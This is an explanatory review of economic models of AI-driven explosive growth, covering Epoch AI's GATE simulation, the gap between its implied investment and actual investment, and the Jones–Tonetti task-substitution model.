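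The speed is much less robust. If r is 12 percent and ρ is 2 percent, consumption grows by 10 percent a year at γ = 1 but by only 2 percent at γ = 5. If machines then become 1 percent more productive each year and r rises in proportion, growth reaches 30 percent after about 100 years at γ = 1 and about 250 years at γ = 5. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) reports a similar spread in a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania, where the two growth rates differ because saving responds differently.

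Full automation also doesn't require AI to become cheap. Trammell and Korinek show that rising wages would eventually make even expensive robots profitable. Suppose a robot can do any job and costs C dollars. Firms will build it once

capital per worker > C × (capital share/labour share).

Erdil and Besiroglu's figures of $70 trillion of US capital and 165 million workers give about $424,000 of capital per worker. With a labour share of 60 percent, a robot that cost less than about $636,000 would already be worth building. If capital per worker grew by 2 percent a year, a $2 million robot would become profitable in just under 60 years. A higher cost delays full automation but doesn't prevent it, as long as the robot can be built at some price and capital per worker keeps growing.

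Automating research alone is less certain to raise long-run growth because the outcome depends on λ and β separately, not only on their ratio. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of one third for the ratio is compatible with both being large or both close to zero. If both are zero, extra research effort may raise growth only up to a ceiling, perhaps because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. With automated research, growth would then reach the ceiling sooner and stay there.

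A temporary surge is easier to defend. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if software matched the brain's efficiency, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips had been doubling every ten months. During the surge, the virtual researchers could develop machines that automate production, which would make the acceleration permanent.

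Trammell and Korinek describe another way automation can lower wages, which, unlike the earlier example, doesn't involve land. Suppose one sector uses only robots, while another combines workers with equipment. When robots improve, investors move capital from equipment to robots, so workers have fewer tools. If equipment earns 40 percent of income in the workers' sector, each 1 percent improvement in robots lowers wages by about two thirds of a percent. Wages rise only if technology that helps workers improves more than two thirds as fast as robots do.

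### The premise that produces the agreement

In all of these models, human labor is the one input that saving cannot increase, and automation replaces it. Once investors can buy AI workers with output, all the inputs can grow together, and the production function becomes Y = A × K or close to it.

In Erdil and Besiroglu's second model, investors divide their spending between AI workers and other capital in a fixed proportion, so the two stocks grow at the same rate and the Cobb–Douglas function reduces to a constant multiplied by total capital. The fully automated task model behaves the same way, as does the earlier CES example with σ above 1 once capital is abundant. In all three, saving alone can sustain growth if each unit of capital produces enough.

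Some of the conditions are even identical. Erdil and Besiroglu's requirement that κ + λ/β exceed 1 is Aghion and colleagues' singularity condition for fully automated research, with η = 1. Both therefore give a threshold of 68 percent, and citing them as two models in agreement counts the same inequality twice.

Explosive growth may not require AI to do every task. In GATE, a simulation model from the research group Epoch AI, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI does only 30 percent of tasks, according to the group's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux*. However, Aghion and colleagues showed that the remaining human tasks can also prevent an explosion, so predictions of explosive growth also rest on an assumption about how much those tasks limit growth.

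### Does agreement between models count as evidence?

The biologist Richard Levins gave the classic argument for comparing models in a 1966 paper on population biology. Every model simplifies, so he proposed studying a problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. If they lead to the same result, he argued, that result is less likely to depend on any one model's simplifications.

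Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni defended this method for economics in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (2010), arguing that it guards against the mathematical artefacts that Houkes and colleagues describe. Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova replied in *Buyer Beware* (2011) that the models compared usually share idealised assumptions. The models are therefore not independent, and their agreement cannot confirm those assumptions.

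The reviews show that the explosive growth result does not depend on a particular form of the idea production function, on immediate investment, or even on technical progress. This supports the conditional claim that growth will be much faster than today if AI can replace labour in nearly all tasks and investment can multiply AI cheaply. Agreement between the models provides no evidence that AI will meet this condition, because every model assumes that it will.

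Davidson treats economic history as evidence that growth accelerates when labour can grow with output. Before about 1880, higher output led to more people, so labour grew with output. Growth in world output also accelerated, from 0.03 percent a year in 5000 BCE to 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. Then richer families began having fewer children, so higher output no longer led to more people, and growth stopped accelerating. Michael Kremer had already explained the long acceleration with much the same equations, using population where the AI models use capital.

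The historical data test part of the models' shared premise, which the models alone cannot do. But the figures for early periods are uncertain, and a simple curve fitted to the whole series reaches infinity by 2047. Applying the data to AI also assumes the most disputed point, that AI adds to the economy as extra people did. An extra person in 1400 could do anything that other people did, and also needed food, clothes and a house. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, argue that AI differs from a million new workers entering the economy.

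The economist Matt Clancy doubts that growth models work so far outside past experience. Economists try to choose simplifications that do not decide the answer, but one that is harmless at 2 percent growth may be decisive at 20 percent. AEI's *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* quotes his comparison of a decade of 20 percent growth to about 90 years of ordinary progress. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu answers that growth has accelerated on this scale before, with farming and with industry, and that poor countries have often grown by more than 10 percent a year while catching up with rich ones.

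The second part of that answer is weaker than the first. Countries catching up with richer ones have built factories and trained workers very quickly, but they were mostly adopting existing technology and could often sell to richer markets. A world economy growing at 30 percent would have no existing technology to catch up to and no richer markets to sell to.

### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

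Moll and Imas accept that growth theory allows explosive growth, and they point out that a textbook Solow model, in which people save a fixed share of output and technology is exogenous, can produce it with innocuous-looking parameter values. With full automation and no technical progress, growth is again saving per unit of capital minus depreciation, so it depends heavily on how much output each dollar of capital produces. At the earlier rates of 25 percent for saving and 5 percent for depreciation, growth is 5 percent if a dollar of capital produces 40 cents of output a year, roughly the US ratio today. At 60 cents it is 10 percent, and at $1.40 it is 30 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu's main case, with AI workers at $15,000 each, implies $1.50 of output a year per dollar of capital.

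Moll and Imas dispute the timing in forecasts of explosive growth. They consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. Because growth rates are easy to misjudge, they suggest thinking first about how rich people will be. An economy that grows 4.7 percent a year doubles in 15 years. At 16.6 percent, it becomes 10 times larger in 15 years and 100 times larger in 30.

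They argue that double-digit growth on this schedule needs five assumptions to hold together:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People continue to spend heavily on what machines produce.
3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. Technology grows explosively because AI automates research.

The first assumption matters most for forecasts of the next decade or two. Erdil and Besiroglu argue, among other things, that automation over a short period could raise output enough to count as explosive growth, even without a lasting feedback loop. In the task model with σ = 0.5, raising the automated share from half to nine tenths makes the ceiling on output 25 times higher. If output rose from the old ceiling to the new one in 15 years, the economy would grow by 24 percent a year. If the same rise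 took 50 years, growth would be less than 7 percent a year.

The third assumption could fail if firms invest slowly, which would lower growth by an amount that depends on the lag, or if people save less, as in Fernández-Villaverde's model. Output could also go unsold if displaced workers cut their spending, but these models exclude that possibility, as do Korinek and colleagues' scenarios.

In these models, cyber incidents would reduce growth less than the fourth assumption suggests. If attacks destroyed an extra 5 percent of the capital stock each year, growth would be 5 percentage points lower, so an economy growing by 30 percent a year would still grow by 25 percent. Attacks could do more damage by making firms unwilling to rely on AI, but this would appear in the models as slower automation.

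The fifth assumption is not strictly necessary. Erdil and Besiroglu's second model reaches 30 percent growth with no technical progress, and Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone is enough for a dramatic acceleration. But both results assume machines that can already do nearly all physical and mental work. Deploying such machines across the economy within 15 years would probably require much faster research, so the fifth assumption is reasonable for Moll and Imas's time horizon.

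Moll has bet on his view. He and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against fast growth, and the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 on it. Under the terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll's side loses if US real GDP per head in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level reached at least a year earlier. Because the comparison is with the previous peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count.

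These odds imply a 20 percent chance of fast growth, but they are an imperfect measure of the bettors' beliefs. A person who expects to be much richer after an explosion has less use for winnings then, and may want a probability well above 20 percent before betting on it. The bet also cannot test the models' main claim, which is that growth would explode if most jobs were automated. Moll would win even if the economy grew by an extraordinary 12 percent a year until 2033, and the claim could still be true if most jobs had not been automated by then.

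### Spending on what machines cannot make

One objection from economists who reviewed Davidson's report concerns the second assumption. If products are complements, spending shifts towards those that improve slowly, which lowers overall growth (Baumol's cost disease).

Suppose people spend half their income on machine-made products and half on services. Output per unit of input grows by 30 percent a year for the products and 2 percent a year for the services. The next table shows total growth for three values of σ between the two groups.

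| σ | At the start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | 7.5% | 3.6% |
| 0.9 | 16% | 14% | 12% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |

At any σ below 1, growth eventually falls to 2 percent, the rate of the slowest group. If AI could improve *every* product by at least 20 percent a year, growth would never fall below 20 percent. The objection therefore depends on whether there will still be important products that machines cannot make or improve.

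Some work may remain human because buyers want a person to do it. Korinek suggests childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI as examples. A reviewer of Davidson's report expected people to value some products because they were slow and handmade. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that such objections may underestimate an AI that can flexibly replace people across a wide range of tasks. Their reply is stronger for goods than for these services, because making a robot more capable doesn't make it human.

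Davidson replied to the reviewers that demand could grow a long way before it ran into such limits. Average world income is about a sixth of the US average, so bringing everyone up to the US level would require about six times today's output. This is a good argument against an early limit, but at 30 percent annual growth, output would reach that level in less than seven years. He also noted that people may never have enough of some things, such as better health, and that countries competing for military power may spend more as weapons improve. If enough spending goes to such products, they behave like substitutes, and the fast-growing part of the economy makes up a larger share of the total.

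The same reviewers distinguished productivity from output. People who become much richer may choose to work less, as they have over the past century. This matters little if machines do the work, but people could also decide that they have enough machines and stop saving to build more. Output would then not grow explosively, even though the economy was capable of it.

Scarce materials and energy raise a similar problem. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* quotes the historian Ian Morris, who says the world doesn't have enough of the resources it now uses to produce 30 times as much. At the historical growth rate of 3.5 percent a year, the economy would take about a century to become 30 times larger, which leaves time to find alternatives, but at 30 percent a year it would take only 13 years.

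Trammell and Korinek reply that natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income and that people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth as sunlight. This suggests that resources would not stop an explosion from starting. But if energy use grew as fast as output, 30 percent annual growth would use up a 5,000-fold margin in about 32 years. The elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs is also much lower over short periods than over long ones, and very fast growth would leave little time to adjust.

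### Falling research productivity

Critics also object to the increasing returns in Erdil and Besiroglu's first model, in which research makes growth accelerate. They cite Bloom and colleagues' finding that research productivity in the United States halves every 13 years, so research effort has to grow by about 5.3 percent a year just to keep growth constant.

The model already includes this decline, because a positive β means that research gets harder. The estimate of 0.32 for λ/β comes from the same data, and is the ratio of knowledge growth (1.7 percent a year) to growth in research effort (5.3 percent). With fully automated production and a 5 percent land share, the result would fail only if research were less than a sixth as responsive to effort as Bloom and colleagues estimate. The objection is much stronger if goods production still depends on people, because explosive growth then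 requires λ/β to exceed 1.

A better version of the objection is that β may not stay constant. Trammell and Korinek note that if only a finite number of technologies can exist, β must eventually rise without limit, and technical progress must end. This would rule out a singularity but might do little to slow growth in the meantime. An economy with fully automated production could keep growing by adding machines until land or another resource became scarce.

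### What happens without each assumption

The final table starts with an economy that has fully automated production, technology that improves at a constant rate, and no important scarce resource. Growth in this economy accelerates without limit but does not reach a singularity. Each row changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Alternative | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| Machines do every task | People keep a fixed share of complementary tasks | Speeds up at first, then returns to ordinary rates |
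| Investment can multiply AI | The number of AI workers is fixed | One-off rise in output, then ordinary growth |
| AI workers are cheap | They cost as much as robots that barely pay | Acceleration continues, but may take a century or more to reach 30% |
| Spending follows what machines make | People also want complementary human-made products | Falls towards the rate of the slowest product |
| Saving is a fixed share of output | People save less as they grow richer | Acceleration continues, but growth may start close to today's rate |
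| Investment takes effect at once | An average lag of two years | Acceleration continues, with a rate of 30% reduced to about 21% |
| Little capital is destroyed | Cyber incidents destroy an extra 5% a year | Acceleration continues, with growth 5 points lower |
| Technology keeps improving | Technology stops improving | Constant, and above 30% only if machines are cheap and saving is high |
| No resource is scarce | Land has a fixed 5% share of income | Fast but constant |
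| No resource is scarce | An essential resource has no good substitute | Speeds up, then slows to the rate at which people learn to use less of the resource |
| Research proceeds at a given pace | AI automates research too, and λ and β are positive constants | Singularity |

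## The GATE simulation model and its gap from observed investment

The models behind the case for explosive growth assume that investment can multiply AI, but most don't include the choice of how much to invest. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, does. It is an integrated assessment model, a term from climate economics for a model that joins a physical process, in this case computing, to an economy. Investment buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, and automation raises output, some of which pays for more computing. Because GATE models the investment choice, it also predicts how much the world should already be spending on AI. Its figure for 2025 was about 60 times what the largest investors spent.

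### From investment to automated tasks

GATE measures AI resources as effective compute, which is the number of operations that chips can perform multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Investors can increase effective compute by buying more chips or by paying for research into better chips or algorithms. A better algorithm gets more out of every chip already installed, while a better chip design helps only new purchases. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, considers this difference central to investment and knew of no earlier model that included it.

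GATE models both hardware and software research with the idea production function. In Epoch AI's documentation, λ/β is 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software, far above the estimate of about one third for the economy as a whole. Progress slows as the efficiency of each technology approaches a ceiling, which is 10,000 times the 2025 level for software and 100,000 times for hardware.

Buying chips quickly is expensive because new chip factories take about two years to build. Under the default settings, if the world buys as many chips in a year as it already has, each new chip costs ten times the normal price.

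Effective compute then determines the share of tasks AI can do. In 2025 the largest training run uses 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the share is 10 percent. It stays there until effective training compute reaches about 10^30.5 operations, then rises by about 15 percentage points with every tenfold increase, reaching 100 percent at 10^36.5. Running a trained system for longer on hard tasks can substitute for a roughly 300-fold increase in training compute. With that substitution, the largest training run has to grow about 230-fold before automation starts to rise, and about 200-million-fold before AI can do every task.

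These thresholds are very uncertain. The upper one comes from Ajeya Cotra's estimates, which compare AI training with the human brain and with evolution, and Epoch AI considers values from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ plausible. Epoch AI lists the two thresholds and the returns to hardware and software research as the parameters that matter most. In the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) found little justification for the curve that links compute to automation.

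### From automated tasks to output

The chips that are not training new systems run "digital workers", which can perfectly replace people in any task AI can do. A CES formula combines the tasks, with the exponent ρ set to −0.65. Since ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

σ = 1/(1 − ρ) = 1/1.65 ≈ 0.61.

Tasks are therefore complements, but the value comes from estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in the whole economy, which range from 0.45 to 0.87, rather than from evidence on substitution between tasks.

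A Cobb–Douglas function combines this labour with ordinary capital, which has an exponent of 0.35. Total factor productivity is constant, so without AI, output would in the long run grow only as fast as the workforce, at 0.25 percent a year.

In GATE, an imaginary planner decides how much of the world's output people consume and how to divide the rest among ordinary capital, chips and research. The planner maximises the lifetime well-being of a typical household and discounts the future at 5 percent a year. Because the planner knows from the start that AI will eventually be able to do every task, it is worth spending heavily on AI years before the returns arrive. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, another reviewer, thought GATE better than earlier models at showing how the earnings from automation pay for more chip factories.

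### The default run and three add-ons

In the default run, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, and it passes Davidson's threshold of 30 percent a year when AI can do between 50 and 70 percent of tasks. Epoch AI's researchers had expected full automation to produce explosive growth, but the size of the effect at partial automation surprised them.

The dates are much harder to believe. In GATE, world output grows by 23 percent in 2027, which Epoch AI considers extremely unlikely. Benzell and Fradkin put the chance at around one in a thousand, and Benzell said such growth would most easily come from a rebound after much of the economy was destroyed in 2026. Epoch AI says GATE's results are conditional on its assumptions and are not the group's forecasts.

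To make the model less aggressive, its developers built three optional add-ons:

- **Research externalities.** Companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, so they do less of it. The planner acts as if research spending were a tenth as large as it is.
- **Investor uncertainty.** Investors think there is a 50 percent chance that AI will never get beyond 30 percent of tasks, and a 50 percent chance that it will reach all of them.
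- **No labour reallocation.** People whose tasks AI takes over cannot move to the remaining human tasks.

With all three switched on, growth is still 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their twentieth-century peaks. Growth becomes explosive around full automation.

The add-ons slow automation but do not stop it. Even when investors doubt that AI will reach every task, the simulation follows the most optimistic outcome they consider possible, so their doubts always turn out to be wrong. The model still produces explosive growth with the add-ons, largely because it still assumes complete automation, which removes the human bottleneck.

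### Tighter bottlenecks

Epoch AI also reports that much stricter bottlenecks between tasks typically fail to prevent a large acceleration, though it gives no growth rates for those runs. The production function allows a rough check. If digital workers are so plentiful that only human tasks limit the total, the combined labour input when AI can do a share f of tasks is

(0.9/(1 − f))^(1/(1 − σ))

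times what it was when AI could do 10 percent. If people cannot change tasks, the exponent is σ/(1 − σ). The next table gives the multiple for GATE's default σ and for the two ends of the range that the model allows.

| σ | Can people change tasks? | f = 30% | f = 50% | f = 70% | f = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 (ρ = −5) | Yes | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 14 |
| 0.61 (ρ = −0.65) | No | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 29 |
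| 0.61 (ρ = −0.65) | Yes | 1.9 | 4.4 | 16 | 264 |
| 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | Yes | 4.5 | 34 | 729 | 530,000 |

Output rises by the same multiples if capital keeps pace. If the share of tasks AI can do rises from 30 to 50 percent in five years, output grows by about 19 percent a year at the default σ and 8 percent at the lowest. Epoch AI's claim looks right for automation at that speed. But if the same increase takes 20 years, output grows by 4.4 percent a year at the default σ and 2 percent at the lowest. Slowing automation from five years to 20 therefore reduces growth more than lowering σ from its default to the lowest value GATE allows.

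The link between 30 percent automation and 20 percent growth therefore depends on how fast the automated share is rising. In GATE, that speed depends on the planner's investment.

Fast growth lasts only if AI automates all tasks. Epoch AI says that if automation stops at 80 percent of tasks, results up to that point are generally similar to those under full automation. The formula above implies that output could by then be 45 times larger at the default σ, but only 6 times larger at σ = 0.17. In both cases growth would then fall back towards 0.25 percent a year, since GATE has no other source of technical progress.

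All these checks keep σ the same for every pair of tasks and at every date. Benzell and Fradkin object that this gives hedge trimming and bus driving the same elasticity as any other pair. Golub objects to holding σ constant over time, because an AI system that makes experienced workers more valuable today may later replace or supervise them. He suspects that many of GATE's qualitative predictions could change if σ varied over time, but testing this would require new equations.

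### Predicted and actual investment

In GATE's default run, investment in AI in 2025 is about $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. Epoch AI gave a figure of nearly $20 trillion a year when the model launched and called it unrealistic.

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, the largest investors in data centres, spent roughly $400 billion on capital equipment in 2025, and early in 2026 they planned to spend about $650 billion that year. Those sums are around half a percent of world output. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It would take more than 600 companies spending at Anthropic's current rate to reach $25 trillion a year.

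The add-ons close little of this gap. Adding research externalities barely changes simulated investment in 2025. Adding investor uncertainty lowers it from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, or $16 trillion, which is still about 40 times what the four companies spent.

The gap is smaller when measured in chips than in dollars, because most of the planner's spending is a premium for getting chips quickly, and real investors paid far less per chip. When GATE launched, Epoch AI reported that spending on computing hardware alone could exceed 10 percent of world output, or about $11 trillion. If the existing stock of AI chips were worth $500 billion, GATE's cost formula implies that $11 trillion would buy new chips worth only about $660 billion at normal prices. The planner would be paying about 17 times the normal price to get them within the year.

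Growth has also stayed ordinary, with world output rising by about 3 percent in 2025. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), describes a sharp rise in data-centre investment but finds that AI's effects on aggregate productivity still appear small.

However, ordinary growth is not a second failure of the model, because GATE's forecast of 23 percent growth for 2027 assumes that the world began investing trillions of dollars in 2025, which it did not. A fairer test of the model's other equations would use actual investment. Epoch AI's documentation puts the existing trend in training compute at about a 100,000-fold increase per decade. On that trend, the largest training run would not become 230 times larger until late 2029, which is when automation would start to rise. Software progress could bring this forward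 by a year or two. GATE's link from compute to output is therefore compatible with the slow growth of 2025 and 2026, but this is weak support because many other models are too.

Direct tests of whether AI can replace workers are more informative. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. This is one employer's test, but it suggests it is still too early to treat AI as a perfect substitute for a person in at least some research work.

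### A wrong model or wrong investors?

Epoch AI attributes the planner's spending to the value of automating labor. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI could capture much of that by doing their work. Reaching full automation even slightly sooner could therefore justify an enormous investment today.

Epoch AI considers several reasons why real investors spend so much less. They may expect regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, or worry about the cost of robots. They may also be conforming to others, or assuming the future will resemble the past. Epoch AI could not identify the main cause, and it accepts that investors may know something GATE leaves out. It still treats the result as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI, which it weighs against the harm AI development might do.

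Golub's review shows why that inference needs care. Markets do what a planner would choose only under strong conditions, including complete markets and full payment for the benefits of research. Some departures from these conditions can lead to too much investment, because companies competing for a monopoly may overinvest and do not bear the full cost of the dangers they create. Golub therefore doubts that there is obviously too little AI research.

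Before blaming either the investors or the structure, one would have to rule out the parameters, and the published results do not. One candidate is γ, the strength of people's wish to keep consumption even over time, which GATE sets at 1.45 within a permitted range of 1 to 6. Suppose that investment today would bring full automation forward from year eleven to year ten, that the extra year is worth $50 trillion at today's scale, and that this value grows with output at 20 percent a year. For a household whose consumption grows as fast as output, its value today is

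$50 trillion × e^(−10 × [5% + (γ − 1) × 20%]).

That is about $12 trillion at γ = 1.45 but only $0.6 trillion at γ = 3, so a moderately higher γ reduces the value of haste by 95 percent. The calculation is rough because a different γ would also change the path of growth, but it suggests that parameter values could account for much of the gap.

Some of GATE's default values do not fit today's economy even without AI. An extra dollar of ordinary capital adds about 8.6 cents a year to output (0.35 × $110 trillion/$450 trillion), of which 6.5 cents covers depreciation. The net return of about 2 percent is below the planner's 5 percent discount rate, so without AI the planner would let the stock of factories and buildings shrink. Some differences between the planner's investment and today's are therefore unrelated to AI.

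Epoch AI says it plans to publish a sensitivity analysis, but as of December 2026 its documentation still listed this as future work. The documentation also warned that the method for solving the model becomes unreliable in some parameter ranges. Until someone searches the permitted ranges for a run that matches observed investment, it will remain unclear whether the gap comes from GATE's parameter values or its equations.

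Interest rates also give some evidence of what investors expect. In GATE, savers who expect their consumption to grow by 20 percent a year would demand a real return of 5% + 1.45 × 20% = 34 percent, but real interest rates in rich countries are a few percent. Investors as a group evidently do not expect growth like GATE's in the near future, which explains why they invest less than GATE's planner would. The investment gap is good evidence that investors do not share the planner's certainty about full automation. It is much weaker evidence about whether investors' beliefs are correct, because GATE assumes full automation and cannot test it.

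### Criticisms from both sides

Critics who find GATE too aggressive point to what it leaves out. The model treats a task as automated as soon as AI can do it, with no delay before firms adopt the technology, and it doesn't require robots for physical work. It also omits market power, although companies with little competition might supply fewer digital workers at higher prices. All of these factors would slow growth, and the adoption delay matters most for the model's results by date.

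AI researchers have criticised GATE for the opposite reason. In GATE, money funds research on algorithms, and better AI helps that research only by making the economy larger. Some researchers expect AI systems to improve their own software so quickly that capabilities rise sharply without more chips or much economic growth. GATE can produce software gains of several factors of ten in a year only if the economy grows by more than 1,000 percent. GATE also holds TFP constant, which excludes the feedback from research to growth that produces a singularity in the model of Aghion and colleagues. Adding general research would raise growth, and for many parameter values it would make consumption infinite at a finite date, which the planner's equations cannot handle.

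Epoch AI takes the criticism from both sides as a reason for moderate confidence. It argues that people are probably overconfident if they put the chance of growth exceeding 30 percent a year this century at less than 1 percent or more than 99 percent. This modest conclusion would be reasonable even without GATE. The criticisms do not show that the model's errors cancel out, because the errors may affect different periods. Slow adoption and missing robots matter most in the early years, while a software feedback loop could take effect suddenly at any time.

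Epoch AI also worries that each added bottleneck makes it harder to tell whether a result comes from the model or was forced by the modellers. The concern is fair, but it applies equally to the default settings. The modellers also chose to assume that the planner has no uncertainty and that labour moves freely between tasks, and both assumptions speed up growth.

### How climate economists separated the two kinds of uncertainty

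Climate economists have faced the same problem with their own integrated assessment models, and they measured how much of the models' disagreement came from parameters and how much from structure. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (Kenneth Gillingham, William Nordhaus and colleagues, 2018) compared six models built by different teams, using three uncertain inputs that all six could take: population growth, productivity growth, and the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually causes.

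In the first stage of the comparison, each team ran its model with every combination of five values for each input, 125 runs in all, and then repeated the runs with a carbon tax. Gillingham and colleagues fitted a simple equation to each model's results to estimate its output for any input values without running it again. In the second stage, they gave each input a probability distribution, the same one for every model, and drew many random values from it. The spread of results within one model measured the uncertainty from parameters, and the differences between models given the same inputs measured the uncertainty from structure.

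Suppose one model forecasts 2 degrees of warming for a low value of an input and 4 degrees for a high value, while another forecasts 2.5 and 4.5. Changing the input moves the forecast by 2 degrees, and changing the model moves it by half a degree. Variance squares these differences, so the input accounts for 94 percent of the variance in the forecasts.

Gillingham and colleagues compared six models and found that uncertainty about the parameters mattered more than differences between the models. Their comparison can't capture uncertainty from a process that all six models omit, so the finding could be an example of what Wimsatt calls illusory robustness.

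No comparable study appears to exist for models of AI and growth. Wossnig uses Sobol indices to divide uncertainty among the parameters of one model. Trammell and Korinek compare many model structures, but mostly through theory and without common probability distributions. GATE's developers have called for a shared collection of models and for exercises that compare the models' forecasts.

Such a comparison would be harder for AI than it was for climate, because the six climate models could all accept the same three inputs, while AI models start from different ones. GATE uses the compute required for full automation, Korinek and colleagues' model uses the share of tasks AI affects by 2030, and Acemoglu's model uses an average cost saving. Modellers could avoid this problem by giving every model the same σ and the same path for the automated share, but this would disable the part of GATE that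 explains automation.

The models' outcomes are also hard to compare. Climate models mostly differ in the size of an effect, but some AI models imply steady growth and others a singularity, and the variance across forecasts is not meaningful when some of them are infinite. A comparison would need an outcome that is finite in every model, such as the probability that growth exceeds 30 percent by a given year.

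## The Jones–Tonetti model: how tasks that resist automation slow growth

GATE predicts automation from computing power, using thresholds that nobody has measured. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti instead estimate how quickly machines have taken over tasks in the United States since 1950, fit a growth model to that record and use it to project future income. In one projection, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent above its old trend. In another, where machines improve faster, income becomes infinite before 2060.

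The March 2026 draft states that all of these numbers may change, and the slides Jones presented in May already contain slightly different ones.

### How the model works

Output is a CES combination of a fixed list of tasks. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is set to 0.3, so every task is a weak link that can hold down total output. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) retells Jones's favourite illustration, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 because one seal failed.

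Within each task, machines and people are perfect substitutes:

output of a task = machine productivity × capital + human productivity × labour.

Both productivities differ from task to task and change over time. Firms decide when to automate each task, whereas in the earlier model by Aghion and colleagues the modeller chooses the path of automation. Suppose a worker costs $30 an hour and completes 10 units of a task, while a machine costs $16 an hour and completes 4. The worker costs $3 per unit and the machine $4, so the firm keeps the worker until the machine can complete more than 5.3 units an hour.

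If machines improve smoothly, firms automate a task when a machine can do it for the same cost as a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because productivity on the task then grows at the rate machines improve instead of the rate people do. Automation also makes workers more productive, as in the model by Aghion and colleagues. At σ = 0.3, worker productivity rises by 1/(1 − σ) = 1.43 percent for every 1 percent of the remaining human tasks that machines take over.

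Jones and Tonetti assume that the list of tasks never grows, and they treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. This assumption leaves out new kinds of human work, which Korinek and colleagues include in two of their three scenarios.

### What unlimited output of some tasks is worth

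Suppose AI could perform certain tasks in unlimited quantities, and that these tasks account for a share s of GDP today. In a CES function, Y^ρ is a sum with one term for each task, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. In a competitive economy, each task's share of that sum equals its share of spending. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so a task's term shrinks to zero as its output goes to infinity. The other terms stay the same. The sum therefore falls to (1 − s) times its old value, and

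new output/old output = (1 − s)^(1/ρ) = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. For cognitive work, Jones and Tonetti note that about two thirds of GDP goes to labour and suppose that half of this pays for cognitive tasks, so s = 1/3. The table shows how many times larger output becomes.

| σ | Unlimited software (s = 2%) | Unlimited cognitive work (s = 1/3) | Unlimited cognitive work, and displaced workers change tasks |
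|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 | 1.19 | 1.48 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 38 | 54 |

At σ = 1, output becomes infinite even if only software becomes infinitely productive. At σ = 0.3, infinitely productive cognitive work raises output by only 19 percent, which adds less than 2 percentage points to annual growth if the increase is spread over a decade.

The 19 percent figure is too low for an economy that can adjust, because the formula leaves output in all other tasks unchanged, which means that the people who used to do cognitive work produce nothing. In the last column, they move into the remaining human tasks, doubling the labour there, and the gain at σ = 0.3 rises to 48 percent. Both figures describe a single rise in the level of output and exclude any effect on research.

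The gain from cognitive work varies from 19 percent to a factor of 38 across the range of σ. No other parameter in the formula is nearly as uncertain, so the case for modest effects depends on evidence that σ is low.

### How strong is the evidence that σ is low?

Nobody has measured the elasticity between tasks across a whole economy. Jones and Tonetti rely on estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, which are almost always below 1. Sebastian Gechert and colleagues argue for an average of 0.3 in a 2022 meta-analysis. Its title stresses method choices and publication bias, which suggests that the average depends on how one corrects for them. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval found values between 0.5 and 0.7, and Alwyn Young found about 0.4 to 0.5.

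Jones and Tonetti argue that these estimates are upper bounds on σ. When machines become cheaper, firms use more of them in already automated tasks and also automate more tasks. Estimates of capital–labour substitution include both responses, while σ describes only the first. By this argument, GATE's value of 0.61, which comes from the same kind of estimate, is more likely to be too high than too low.

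These estimates are upper bounds, so the true σ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.3 if Gechert and colleagues are right, and as high as 0.7 if Oberfield and Raval are right. The estimates also describe past tasks and technologies. Over several decades, firms can redesign a product so that it no longer needs a slow task, which would make tasks better substitutes than they would be if the list of tasks were fixed.

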